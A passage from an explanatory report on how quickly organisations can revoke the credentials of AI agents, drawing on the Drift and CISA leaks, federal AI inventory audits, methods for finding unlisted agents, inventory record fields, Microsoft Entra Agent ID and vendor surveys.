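People can also be wrong about what their own credentials allow. Demir and colleagues contacted a developer who maintained firmware for radio transmitters in drones and toys, and whose GitHub key was on a public website. The developer replied that the key could only read public code, but then checked, found that it gave full access, and revoked it. Several other owners who called their keys harmless were also wrong.

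A survey by Axiad, another identity company, found similar overconfidence. Digital IT News' *Axiad Blind Spots Report Reveals Gaps in Identity Risk Readiness* reports that 64 per cent of 312 senior leaders at US companies said they had a complete, real-time picture of identity risk, but only 43 per cent said they could work out within minutes everything a compromised high-privilege account could reach.

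Logs are better evidence than surveys because they record when an issuer received a command and when a system last accepted a credential. Survey respondents who are asked how long revocation usually takes have to decide what counts as the start, recall cases that colleagues may have handled, and summarise them in one answer. If their organisation has had no recent incident, they may only be guessing how well its plan would work. Surveys still show where staff expect delays, and slow answers are probably more reliable than fast ones because few people overstate how long their own team takes.

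### The Drift theft

The first known misuse of Drift's stolen tokens was on 8 August 2025, and the tokens were revoked 12 days later, on 20 August. The exposure window was therefore at least 12 days, but it includes any time before the theft was discovered, so time-to-revoke may have been much shorter. If discovery came on 19 August, revocation took about a day. Time-to-revoke was at most 12 days, provided that nobody had noticed the theft before the misuse began.

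Drift could revoke the stolen tokens for all its customers at once because they belonged to one application. For the credentials inside the stolen data, time-to-revoke has to be measured separately for each customer. If the attackers had copied Cloudflare's 104 API tokens by 18 August, those tokens had been exposed for five days before Cloudflare heard of the theft. Cloudflare's own time-to-revoke excludes those five days, although an attacker could have used the tokens throughout that period.

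### The leak at CISA

A 2026 leak at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is documented in more detail. The leak was a contractor's mistake and involved no AI agent, but many of the exposed credentials were of the kinds that agents use. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the contractor had switched off GitHub's protection against publishing secrets and put passwords and keys for dozens of internal systems in a public repository.

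| Date | Event | Effect on the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | The contractor creates the repository | The earliest possible exposure begins |
| Late April 2026 | The contractor adds some of the most sensitive secrets | Their exposure begins |
| By 15 May | GitGuardian notifies CISA | Time-to-revoke starts |
| 18 May | KrebsOnSecurity publishes the story | Knowledge of the leak spreads |
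| 20 May | Truffle Security finds that a GitHub key still works, and CISA is told | The agency has a specific warning |
| 21 May | The GitHub key no longer works | The clock stops for this key |
| 22 May | CISA is still replacing other credentials | The clock is still running for the incident |

The oldest secrets could have been public for 183 days before the first warning, but the most sensitive ones for only about three weeks. Time-to-revoke was about six days for the GitHub key and more than a week for the whole incident. An attacker with the GitHub key could have read all the code in one of CISA's GitHub organisations and changed the settings of its repositories.

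KrebsOnSecurity's *CISA Admin Leaked AWS GovCloud Keys on Github* (2026) reported that the AWS keys in the repository still worked for 48 hours after it went offline. The takedown date is uncertain. That article appeared on 18 May, which suggests a takedown by 16 May, but Ayrey, in *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported*, puts it on 18 May.

Ayrey counted at least ten different replacement procedures across six or more suppliers, for credentials including AWS keys, database passwords, certificates and tokens for several security products. The GitHub key was also hard to recognise. It sat among dozens of similar files, and a responder had to combine it with an identification number from another file to learn what it gave access to. The key stopped working within about a day of CISA being warned about it specifically. Much of the earlier delay may therefore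 have been triage, although CISA hasn't published when its staff identified each credential or decided to revoke it.

CISA said it had no indication that anyone had compromised sensitive data. Ayrey, whose company sells tools for finding leaked keys, thinks criminals or foreign governments probably noticed the repository, because they also monitor GitHub's public feed.

### What nobody has timed

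None of these tests or surveys reports logged revocation times for AI agents separately. GitGuardian came close when it found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for MCP, the protocol that connects agents to their tools. It confirmed that 2,117 worked, but it hasn't reported how many still worked a month or a year later. Retesting those secrets would be a simple way to start measuring how long revocation takes.

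Surveys that mention AI don't separate agents from other software. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026), most respondents counted service accounts, API keys or tokens, and chatbots as AI identities, so their answers about revocation probably describe mostly ordinary software. Revoking an agent's access could be faster if it uses short-lived tokens, or slower if it has half a dozen credentials and no clear owner.

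Public tests also provide little information about the credentials stolen from Drift. Scanners mostly find static keys in code and on websites. A refresh token taken from a company's servers never appears there, so nobody outside the affected companies can test it daily to see when it stops working. The same is true of cloud sessions and the tokens that sub-agents derive from their parents' tokens.

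*Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a study of credentials exposed in web applications, notes that nobody knows whether organisations repair leaks at similar rates when the warning comes from a paid bug report and when it comes from a passive scan. The CISA case suggests that the warning's content also matters, since the agency disabled the GitHub key soon after hearing exactly which key it was. A study could test this by sending some owners a general notice and others the name of the key, the account behind it and the steps to revoke it.

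## How AI system inventories are compiled and why they are incomplete

After the CISA leak, staff had to work out what dozens of credentials gave access to while some still worked. An organisation can do much of that work in advance by keeping an inventory that links each agent to its credentials and owner. Laws and standards require or recommend AI inventories, but mostly so that managers, regulators and the public can see what the AI is for and how risky it is.

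### What organisations have to list

GOVERN 1.6 of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework calls for a way to inventory AI systems, with funding that reflects the organisation's risk priorities. In the accompanying playbook, NIST recommends making one person or team responsible for the inventory and including every system, or at least the high-risk ones. It also warns that a partial inventory may be less valuable than a full one. NIST is revising the framework and will then update the playbook.

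An inventory that covers only high-risk systems could leave out the support agent. The agent makes no decisions about loans or jobs, but it can access the whole customer database with its credentials.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing AI. In a comparison with the standard's final draft, NIST matches GOVERN 1.6 to the controls on documenting data, tools, computing systems and people. *Understanding ISO 42001 Annex A Control A.4*, by the compliance software vendor ISMS.online, also mentions the components of each AI system. A list of tools would help a responder more than a statement of purpose, but a company can document that its agent uses the customer database without recording which token it uses or who can revoke that token.

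US federal agencies have had to report their AI uses since an executive order of December 2020, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. Each inventory entry is a "use case", a specific scenario in which an agency uses AI. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), lists 23 possible fields for each use case and nine more for those with a high impact on people. The fields cover topics such as purpose, benefits, training data, privacy and testing.

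None of the 32 fields covers the AI's credentials or accounts. A responder could use the contact address, the supplier's name and the name of any system with an authorization to operate, which is a formal security approval. For high-impact uses, agencies must also say whether there is a suitable "fail-safe", but the question is multiple choice, so the answer wouldn't include how to trigger it.

OMB also lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, because listing every instance of AI in commercial software would not be feasible. The 20 include writing code, managing internal help-desk tickets and booking travel accommodation, all of which agents can do. An agency with 200 coding agents, each with its own key, could report them in one line unless it judged the use to be high-impact.

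The EU AI Act requires registration for a narrower group of systems. *Article 49*, reproduced in its original text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to register a high-risk system in an EU database before putting it on the market or into service. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems. A private company that buys an agent has no such duty, so one entry could cover a product used by a thousand companies.

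Providers must also register some systems that they have judged not to be high-risk. The European Commission tried to drop this duty, but legislators kept it and only shortened the form, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the required information, including the provider's contact details and the system's name, purpose and status. It also requires certificates for some high-risk systems, which are approvals from inspection bodies and don't give access to anything.

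It is unclear when registration has to begin. Article 49 of the EU AI Act has a start date of 2 August 2026. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Omnibus amendments postponed the rules for classifying high-risk systems, and the main duties attached to them, to December 2027 and August 2028. The registration duty is in a different part of the Act, so the postponement may not cover it.

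### What auditors found in the federal inventories

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 20 agencies' AI inventories for fiscal year 2022. It found that five agencies gave complete information on every use case they reported, while the other 15 had gaps or errors. These figures cover only the use cases agencies reported, so they don't show how many AI systems were left out.

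GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), checked the agency's AI inventory for omissions. The inventory had 126 active use cases in June 2025, but it lacked both the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities and several tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online. The investigators' unit later planned to submit seven more use cases. Other omissions were likely, because the IRS had not checked thousands of contract documents for AI.

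Many entries also reached the inventory late. Eleven use cases took a year or more to appear. One of them, a tool for spotting possible insider threats, began in November 2022 and entered the inventory in June 2025.

The IRS's first list of AI use cases, from August 2022, had ten entries. GAO found 43 use cases that had started before then but that the IRS didn't add to its internal inventory until 2023 or later. As a rough estimate, the first list covered less than a quarter of the AI already under way, even if all ten entries were among the 43. Part of the shortfall was legitimate, since the 2022 list was public and could omit sensitive projects, and the rules on what to include changed afterwards.

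The US Department of Agriculture's inspector general could not verify that the department's list of 82 operational AI use cases was complete, because the department relied entirely on staff to report their own. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (USDA Office of Inspector General, 2026) also compared the list with the department's security records and found that 73 of the 82 had no authorization to operate and did not appear in those records. A responder searching the security records during an incident would not have found any of the 73, even though another office had listed them.

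The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026). Its first inventory, published in March 2026, listed seven use cases.

ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) reports 3,611 federal AI use cases at 56 agencies for 2025, up from about 2,133 at 41 agencies in 2024. That is a rise of 69 per cent, although the article says the total more than doubled. It attributes part of the growth to wider reporting, so the totals don't show how much more AI the government is using. These audits also don't establish what share of the AI in use the inventories cover.

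### Seven places to look for agents

Staff declarations can record what logs don't, such as why an agent exists and who would object if it stopped. Staff can also report an agent that runs only on someone's laptop. But declarations miss agents that people have forgotten, don't think of as AI or would rather not mention.

**Purchasing records** show which suppliers a company pays and who signed the contract. They miss free tools and agents that staff build themselves, and one contract with a model provider may cover hundreds of agents. Searching contracts for terms such as "AI" can also miss systems. IRS purchasing officials told GAO that contracts describe the result the agency wants and may not mention the technology, though an official who had tried such searches still considered them feasible. The IRS's AI inventory included contract software with an AI search function, but in May 2025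 the purchasing office had no plans to search existing contracts for AI.

**Identity-provider and OAuth consent logs** record which applications have access to company data, what permissions they hold and which employee approved them. They are probably the quickest way to find agents like Drift, which worked through OAuth tokens. They miss static API keys and access that an employee approved directly at a service outside the identity provider. An application's name may also not indicate that it contains an agent.

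Cloud accounts hold lists of service accounts and keys, often with the date each was last used. If a service account regularly calls a hosted AI model, an agent may be using it, though ordinary programs call models too. A search of the company's own cloud accounts will miss an agent running in an account that a team opened with its own payment card.

**Code and configuration scans** look for agent frameworks, model providers' web addresses and MCP configuration files. GitGuardian found that such files can also contain working credentials. A scan can find an agent that hasn't run for a year, but it doesn't show whether the code is running anywhere. It also misses agents that staff build in a supplier's web interface, because no code enters the company's repositories.

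**Device scans** look for agent programs, browser extensions and configuration files on staff computers. They don't cover personal devices or agents on a supplier's servers.

Network traffic shows which machines connect to model providers, so it can expose agents that nobody declared. But encryption usually hides the content, and an employee using a chatbot can look much like an agent. A company also can't see traffic between two of its suppliers. When Drift read a customer's Salesforce data, the connection ran from Drift's servers to Salesforce without crossing the customer's network.

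Suppose the company with the support agent also has three agents that are harder to find. One is a coding agent that runs on an employee's laptop and uses the employee's login. Another is an AI assistant that a supplier added to the company's sales software. The third is an invoice agent that has not run since last year but still has a cloud storage key.

| Source | Support agent | Coding agent on a laptop | Assistant in the sales software | Unused invoice agent |
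|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff declarations | Yes | If the employee reports it | If somebody noticed the change | Unlikely if its builder has left |
| Purchasing records | Only the model provider's contract | Not if it is free | The contract, perhaps with no mention of AI | Only the model provider's contract |
| Identity and OAuth logs | Its database access, if connected | Looks like the employee | Only if it needed new approval | Only an old approval, if it had one |
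| Cloud accounts | Its storage key | No | No | Its storage key |
| Code scans | Yes | Only if its settings are in a repository | No | If the code still exists |
| Device scans | No | Yes | No | No |
| Network traffic | Yes, if monitoring covers the cloud servers | Yes, on the company network | No | No |

No single source shows all four. The assistant is the hardest to find because the supplier runs it and it may not have required a new purchase, key or approval, so the company may have to ask the supplier.

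### Disagreement over what counts as an AI system

IRS officials described the definition of AI to GAO as a moving target. Federal guidance required agencies to list every regression model, even a basic statistical formula, in 2023 but not in 2024, so an inventory could shrink between those years even if the agency kept using all the same systems. Two of the inventories in the fiscal 2022 review contained entries that the agencies later decided were not AI. Officials at the Small Business Administration made the opposite mistake, believing between 2021 and 2023 that they had no AI to report, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026).

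People who agree on what AI is may still disagree on how many inventory entries to list. One IRS entry covered both a tool that translated code between programming languages and a chatbot that answered questions about code. GAO wanted two entries because the tools operated independently, while the IRS defended a single entry because staff used both in the same scenario. GAO's approach is better for revocation because each tool could have its own key, and a responder might need to cut off only one.

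Splitting entries further does not always help. The support agent's two sub-agents may exist for only a morning, so a separate inventory entry for each would soon be out of date. It would be more practical for one entry to describe the support agent and how it creates sub-agents, and for the issuer's logs to record each sub-agent.

### Unapproved agents and AI in existing software

The Agriculture Department's inspector general uses the term "shadow AI" for tools that staff use without the IT department's approval, and blames their use mainly on poor inventory controls. The inspector general doesn't count these tools, which would be difficult when the only source is what staff choose to report. But the 73 use cases without an authorization to operate show how easily AI can go into service without a security review. Staff had declared all 73, so fear of being caught probably doesn't explain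 the missing authorizations.

Staff can also use AI without knowing it. IRS officials responsible for the ID.me contract told GAO that they hadn't realised the company's service used AI. Other officials knew their contracts involved AI but didn't know that the inventory rules applied to it. The IRS policy at the time required staff to report all AI, but neither the policy nor the agency-wide requests for inventory entries explicitly mentioned contractors.

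OMB's rules sensibly cover AI embedded in other software, but they depend on someone noticing when a supplier adds an AI feature, and an ordinary software update may not involve the purchasing office. OMB has also told agencies to require suppliers, who know when their products use AI, to disclose that use where appropriate.

IRS criminal investigators said they might have left tools out of the inventory to avoid revealing information to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested brief entries in the main inventory and a separate, detailed list for the investigators. A company could do the same for agents used in sensitive legal or personnel work, as long as incident responders can open the detailed list at any hour.

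### Borrowed logins, shared keys and missing owners

When an agent uses an employee's login, the identity provider's records list only the employee. The company can look for signs of automation, such as hundreds of requests a minute or activity at four in the morning, but a slow agent that runs only during office hours would look like the employee.

Shared keys can also cause an inventory to undercount agents. If five agents use one key for the model provider, the provider's records show all their activity under that key. A team working from those records may list one agent and miss the other four. Static keys, which are common among MCP servers, are easy to copy between agents, though that doesn't show how many agents share one.

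Agents also lose their owners when people change jobs. After large staff cuts at the IRS in 2025, officials told GAO that the remaining staff could find it harder to tell which AI projects were active, paused or cancelled. In one case, the agency cancelled the contract for a translation tool without consulting the officials responsible for it.

The cuts also affected the inventory. Early in 2025 the IRS suspended its quality reviews, and by May its AI governance team was accepting partial entries, some with only a name, contacts and a business unit. The team preferred a partial entry to none. This makes sense for revocation as well, because a responder can find somebody to call from an entry without the statement of benefits that GAO's criteria require. An entry is much less useful to a responder if its only contact has left the agency, even if it describes the benefits well.

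### Agents that nobody uses any more

The best figures on forgotten agents come from an October 2026 study by Arrakis Security, reported in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026). The company examined thousands of agents in its customers' working systems over 12 weeks. About 76 per cent of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44 per cent for 180 days, but they still had their credentials and connections.

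The 180-day figure is the better measure of neglect. An agent that prepares a quarterly report can be idle for 60 days and still be in regular use, but if it is idle for 180 days, it has missed at least one run. An agent that runs once a year could be idle for 180 days and still be in use.

Idle agents are especially hard to find in logs. A search of the past 60 days of activity would miss about three quarters of the agents Arrakis examined, and a search of the past 180 days would still miss 44 per cent. A company therefore needs sources that list what exists, such as cloud key lists and code repositories, as well as logs of what has been active.

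A dormant agent can also start again. About a quarter of the dormant agents had an unsigned webhook that outsiders could reach. A webhook is a web address that triggers a program when it receives a message, and an unsigned one does not let the program check who sent it. In some cases, anyone who knew the address could start the agent, which would then run with its stored access. Of all the agents in the study, 19 per cent had keys or tokens in their configurations that never expired.

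Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, says that when an agent falls out of use, "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it". That explanation is plausible and fits what happened at the IRS, but the reported figures measure only inactivity. They don't show how many of the idle agents had no owner or were missing from their companies' inventories.

The sample is also limited to Arrakis's customers. Pogorelec doesn't report how many there were, so a few large companies with many abandoned agents could account for much of the result. Agents on personal laptops or borrowed logins may be under-represented because a security product can miss them.

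### Lists that organisations update once a year

The Agriculture Department compiles its inventory through a yearly request to staff, most recently in September 2025. If agents start at random times, the next request comes six months later on average. An agent that runs for three months has a one-in-four chance of being active on the day of the request.

OMB's rules don't fully close this gap. Agencies must report a retired use case for one more year, but only if it appeared in the previous inventory. If a team built an agent in February and dropped it in October, the agent could therefore be missing from the inventories before and after, even if its keys still work.

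More frequent deadlines may not be enough. The IRS already required staff to submit each use case as soon as it started, but many entries were still months or years late. If the inventory updated automatically whenever an issuer created a credential, staff wouldn't have to remember to submit an entry.

The Agriculture Department has agreed to add an AI checklist to every IT purchase and plans to finish by 30 June 2026. Each buyer would have to confirm that the use case is in the inventory. The checklist should catch new products, but not an agent that an employee builds with software the department already owns.

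### Estimating how many agents are missing

Coverage is the share of running agents that the inventory lists. It is hard to measure because the total number of running agents is unknown, but a company can estimate it by comparing the results of two separate searches. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

Suppose a search of OAuth logs finds 120 agents, a code scan finds 90, and 60 appear in both. The logs therefore found 60 of the code scan's 90 agents, or two thirds. If the logs also found two thirds of all the company's agents, the 120 they found are two thirds of 180. The general formula is:

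**estimated total = first count × second count ÷ number in both**

The search of the OAuth logs found 120 agents and the other search found 90, with 60 appearing in both. The estimated total is 120 × 90 ÷ 60, or 180 agents. Together the searches found 150 different agents (120 + 90 − 60), so about 30 remain unseen. An inventory listing all 150 would cover about 83 per cent of the estimated total, and one listing only the 120 from the OAuth logs would cover 67 per cent.

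Chance alone makes the estimate uncertain. A standard formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 161 to 198 agents, which would leave 11 to 48 unseen. This interval assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that an agent found in one is no more or less likely to be found in the other.

That assumption usually fails, because some agents are hard to find by any method. Suppose a company has 200 agents, and each search finds 90 per cent of the 100 that are official projects but only 20 per cent of the 100 that are informal.

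| | Official projects | Informal agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually running | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| First search finds | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Second search finds | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Found by both | 81 | 4 | 85 |
| Found by at least one | 99 | 36 | 135 |

The formula gives 110 × 110 ÷ 85, or about 142. The company would conclude that it had missed seven agents when it had actually missed 65. The searches overlap heavily because both mostly find official projects, and a larger overlap lowers the formula's estimate of the total.

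The error is worse for agents that neither search can find. If the company in the first example had another 60 agents running under employees' logins, the three counts would stay the same and the estimate would still be 180. But the true total would be 240, so the 150 known agents would be 63 per cent of the company's agents instead of 83 per cent.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. An OAuth log may identify an agent by application number, while a code scan identifies the same agent by repository name. If the team fails to recognise 20 of the 60 matches, the overlap falls to 40 and the estimate rises to 270. The estimate can also be too high when the two searches look in different places. A scan of laptops and a scan of cloud servers might have almost no agents in common, and the formula would then produce a total that is far too high.

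The best pair of searches would use different methods but have some chance of finding every kind of agent. A third search helps because the team can then check whether agents found by one search are unusually likely to be found by another, and adjust the estimate. When the searches probably miss the same kinds of agents, the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

The Agriculture Department's AI inventory and security records might together have supported such an estimate. The inspector general checked which inventory entries were missing from the security records. Finding AI systems that were in the security records but missing from the inventory would have been harder, because the department was still exploring ways to flag AI systems in the security records.

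A company can also check its inventory against a random sample of credentials. It might pick 200 working keys, tokens and service accounts from its issuers' records and trace each one to whatever uses it. If 40 belong to agents and the inventory lists the agents behind 22 of them, coverage is about 55 per cent, give or take 15 points. This figure is the share of agents' credentials that a responder could trace, which may differ from the share of agents listed, because an agent with six credentials is six times as likely to be sampled as an agent with one. The sample would also need to include employees' accounts, or it would miss every agent that uses an employee's login.

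## How an inventory speeds up revocation

Suppose the first alert about the support agent comes from the cloud provider instead of the customer database, and it is for a storage key being used from an unfamiliar address. The responder could delete that key within minutes, but would need the inventory to find the agent's other credentials, which the thief may also have.

### The fields that revocation needs

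Surapani and colleagues propose registering each agent with a unique identifier, its owner, its issuer, the tools and users it may work with, and whether it may create sub-agents. In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026), Roy Katmor, chief executive of the identity company Orchid, suggests recording five items: the agent's owner and purpose, the tools it can reach, its credentials, its effective authority (what those credentials really allow), and its behaviour while running.

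Both lists focus on what an agent can do, but a responder also has to know who will be affected if the agent stops. Fourrier's article for The Hacker News includes that question, along with whether the team can rotate the credential safely and whether written instructions exist. A revocation record could combine these suggestions and add the owner's deputy and the date the instructions were last used successfully.

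| Field | Question it answers | Support agent's entry | Stage it shortens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity and state | Which agent is this, and should it be running? | Support agent, active | Triage |
| Owner and deputy | Who can approve cutting it off? | Head of customer support; the duty manager | Decision |
| Every credential and its issuer | What else could the thief have, and who can revoke it? | Refresh and access tokens (database issuer), storage key (cloud provider), API key (model provider) | Triage and execution |
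| Systems reached | Where must access end? | Customer database, file storage, model provider | Propagation |
| Parent and sub-agents | Which other agents share its authority? | No parent; current sub-agents in the issuer's log | Execution |
| Dependent services | What will stop working? | Ticket replies, address corrections for billing, a Friday report that shares the storage key | Decision |
| Revocation procedure | Which commands, in what order, and who may run them? | Link to the written steps | Execution |
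| Date the procedure last worked | Can the responder rely on it? | 3 November | Execution |

Responders must be able to search the inventory by credential, because the alert names a key and not an agent. The record should identify each key by a number or a fingerprint (a short code calculated from the key) and never contain the key itself.

None of these fields speeds up detection directly. But Katmor also recommends comparing an agent's approved purpose with its observed behaviour, which could produce an earlier alert if the support agent suddenly contacted the payroll system.

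### Registered, active, suspended and retired

The record also needs to show whether the agent should have access at all. Surapani and colleagues' four states could apply to the support agent like this:

| State | Access | When the support agent enters it |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | None yet | The company has approved the agent and named an owner |
| Active | Its credentials work | The issuers have created its credentials |
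| Suspended | None, but the owner can restore it | A responder suspects theft or redirection |
| Retired | None, permanently | The company has replaced the agent and keeps the record for investigators |

Surapani and colleagues list many triggers for revocation besides a leaked credential, including a finished task, a cancelled workflow, a changed prompt or model, poisoned memory and unusual calls. A finished task might lead straight to retirement. Suspension suits unusual calls better, since they may turn out to be harmless.

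They would also require a new approval when an agent gains a tool. An agent approved to read a calendar might later get access to email or payments without any change to its code. If nobody updates the record, a responder will cut off its calendar access and miss the rest.

An agent's state in the inventory should change to "suspended" only when every listed system has begun refusing the agent. Until then, the record should show which revocations are unfinished, because changing the state doesn't necessarily revoke anything. For example, if a responder types "suspended" into a spreadsheet, the agent's storage key still opens the files.

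### From one key to the whole agent

The responder searches for the storage key's identifier and finds the support agent. The record lists its other credentials, and the issuer's log shows two sub-agents with a token each. The head of customer support is on holiday, so the responder calls the duty manager. According to the record, stopping the agent will interrupt ticket replies, which staff can write themselves for an afternoon, and billing's address corrections. The Friday report will need a new storage key, but not before Friday. The duty manager approves, and the responder works in this order:

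1. Delete the storage key and deny any sessions started with it, because the thief is using it now.
2. Disable the agent's account at the database's issuer and revoke the refresh token, so that nobody can obtain new access tokens.
3. Revoke the access tokens that the agent and its sub-agents already have, and block those tokens at the database in case they are self-contained.
4. Delete the API key for the model provider.
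5. Cancel scheduled jobs, then check that each system refuses the old credentials.

The responder should revoke any credential that can produce others, such as the refresh token, before the ones it produces. The records sub-agent may keep the separate authority it received from billing if nothing suggests an attacker has reached it too.

Without the inventory record, the responder has a key identifier and perhaps the name of the key's creator, who may have left the company. A search of the code repositories finds the Friday report, because its settings refer to the key. The reporting team agrees to a replacement, and the responder deletes the old key. The security team then closes the incident, even though the support agent's refresh token and API key and its sub-agents' tokens still work.

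The missing record delayed triage while the responder searched, and it delayed the decision while the reporting team worked out what would break. It also led the company to stop the clock, which should still be running, and record too short a time-to-revoke.

### Unknown owners and fear of breaking a service

Fourrier blames slow revocation mainly on unknown owners and teams' fear of breaking a service, but he gives no measurements of the delay each causes. He writes that revoking a leaked secret safely often takes days because the procedure is manual, undocumented or both.

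A March 2026 survey that the identity company Aembit commissioned suggests why owners can be hard to find. Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions* reports that 28 per cent of respondents said the security team leads on agents' identity and access, while 21 per cent named development or engineering, 19 per cent IT and 9 per cent the identity team. These answers concern agents in general, so an organisation that divides responsibility among four teams could still have a named owner for each agent. If the record has no name, however, a responder would have several teams to call.

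Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), apparently about the same survey, reports that 43 per cent of organisations run agents on shared or generic service accounts, 36 per cent give agents their own identities, and 31 per cent let them work under a person's identity. Some do more than one. The fear of breaking something is reasonable when an account is shared, because disabling it stops every program that uses it.

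The incentives probably favour waiting as well. If a responder revokes a key and customer support stops, colleagues will know within minutes who did it, whereas if the responder waits and a thief uses the key, the company may never find out. Revoking a key can still disrupt work when the company has a list of dependent services, but the list lets a manager weigh a specific consequence, such as one late report, instead of a vague fear.

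### Separate lists and registries tied to the issuer

A company can keep its inventory as a separate list, such as a spreadsheet or governance database, or as a registry connected to the system that issues credentials. A separate list can cover credentials from any issuer, but it stays accurate only if people remember to update it. With a connected registry, an agent can't get credentials from that issuer until it is registered, and changing the agent's record can change its access.

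Microsoft's identity provider, Entra, has a registry of this second kind called Agent ID. Each agent has its own identity, created from a template called a blueprint. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026) explains that the blueprint holds the credentials and the agent identity holds the permissions. The agent's software uses the blueprint's credential to get a temporary token for one agent identity, then exchanges that token for an access token to the system the agent needs.

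Microsoft requires every new blueprint and agent identity to have a sponsor, a person or group who answers for the agent's purpose and can disable it. The sponsor is much like the owner in the support agent's record, but Microsoft uses "owner" for an optional technical administrator. It recommends having several owners for backup and planning who will take over when a sponsor leaves.

The requirement guarantees a named sponsor, but not necessarily a useful one. If somebody creates an agent through an application without naming a sponsor, Entra may automatically make that person the sponsor. A developer who set up 50 agents for other departments could become the sponsor of all 50 without knowing what most of them do.

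An administrator can disable a single agent identity or a whole blueprint. Microsoft has advertised that disabling a blueprint "instantly shuts down all associated agents". Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes a narrower effect, in which a disabled identity can no longer authenticate or receive tokens. It doesn't mention tokens that Entra has already issued. A company should assume that a self-contained token may keep working until it expires, unless its own tests show otherwise.

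Which identity to disable depends on what the attacker has. If the attacker has only an agent's access token, disabling that agent may be enough once the token expires. But an attacker with the blueprint's credential could obtain tokens for the blueprint's other agents, so the administrator has to remove that credential or disable the blueprint. Disabling the blueprint also stops every uncompromised agent created from it, which is a reason to avoid putting unrelated agents under one blueprint.

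Disabling is roughly equivalent to suspension, because all the records stay in place. Deletion matches retirement less closely. Deleting a blueprint also removes its agent identities, and Microsoft allows 30 days to undo the deletion, so investigators would need a separate copy of anything they might want after that.

Entra can also help administrators who fear that blocking an agent will break a service. They can write a policy that stops agents from getting tokens and first run it in "report-only" mode, which shows its likely effects without blocking anything. A company could do this on a quiet day and add the results to its list of dependent services. The policy has the same limit as disabling an agent, since Microsoft enforces it when the agent requests a token.

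For the support agent, disabling its Entra identity would stop it from getting new database tokens if the database relied on Entra, but it wouldn't affect the storage key or the model provider's key, which other companies issued. Some agents built with earlier versions of Microsoft's tools have ordinary application accounts instead of agent identities. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, from Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, reports that automatic migration of Copilot Studio agents began in September 2026. Most companies would therefore need both kinds of inventory, with the registry's records linked to a list of credentials from other issuers.

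### The NewCore survey

The most direct evidence linking agent ownership to revocation is a survey from NewCore, an identity company. *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the survey platform Gather asked 214 leaders in November 2026 whether they could cut off an AI agent in a single step, and two thirds could not. Companies with a named owner for every agent were almost three times as likely as the others to have a single-step cut-off.

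Zorz doesn't report how many companies had named owners. If half did and the ratio was exactly three, only about half of the companies with owners could cut off an agent in one step, compared with about a sixth of the rest. Under those assumptions, chance could move the ratio between about two and five in a random sample of this size, but it probably couldn't explain the whole difference.

NewCore's chief executive told Zorz that the identity provider is the natural place to record an agent's owner, because it already issues and revokes the agent's credentials. His rule is that an agent without an owner gets no credential. He argued that when the owner is part of the identity, one action shuts the agent down and everyone knows whom to call.

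Naming owners may have produced the cut-off, but the survey doesn't show that it did. A company might have bought an identity system with a single-step cut-off first and then filled in the owner field because the system required it. Zorz notes that the survey can't establish which came first. A small company with four agents and one identity provider would find it easy both to name owners and to cut off access, and so might a company with a large security budget. People who overrate their controls may also have answered yes to both questions. A company with many agents could test whether naming owners speeds up revocation by assigning owners to a random half of them and comparing how long it takes to revoke each half's access in drills.

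Revoking access in a single step isn't necessarily quick, either. The survey didn't measure how long revocation took, and a leader could count disabling an account as a single step even if the account's tokens kept working for an hour.

The other answers help explain why single-step revocation is rare. Most of the companies let agents sign in with the credentials of the person they work for. Most also use at least three sign-in methods, so one agent can appear under different names in different systems. Only a third limit an agent's permissions to its current task. At more than a quarter, agents already do most of their work without human approval, and most of the leaders expect this to be normal within three years.

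Gather also asked what agents could do without approval and, a few minutes later, what should require approval. Half the leaders named at least one of the same actions in both answers. Most agreed that agents were multiplying and gaining access faster than their controls could keep up. Nine in ten companies had funded agent governance or planned to within a year. But most leaders also said they would deploy more agents if they had better control, so the funding may not reduce the number of agents that are hard to revoke.

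In NewCore (2026), most leaders were confident that they could list every agent at their company, but 60 per cent of the confident leaders had found an unapproved agent in the past year. This finding is a reason for caution about the leaders' other answers. Their confidence may still be justified, because a company that searches well will find unapproved agents and may then have a complete list.

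Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), another seller's survey, found a similar pattern. Of the companies that Okta rates as advanced, 50 per cent could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes, compared with 26 per cent of all companies. Of those it rates as "reactive", 18 per cent couldn't identify or stop such an agent at all. The comparison is partly circular if Okta's rating takes account of how well companies control agents.

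### Cloudflare's four missed credentials

Two companies have published detailed accounts of attacks that succeeded because the company had missed a credential. The first involved no AI agent, but the missed credentials belonged to software. In October 2023, intruders used a breach at Okta to obtain thousands of credentials belonging to the internet company Cloudflare. Cloudflare wrote that month that its response team had worked quickly to identify the complete scope and contain the incident.

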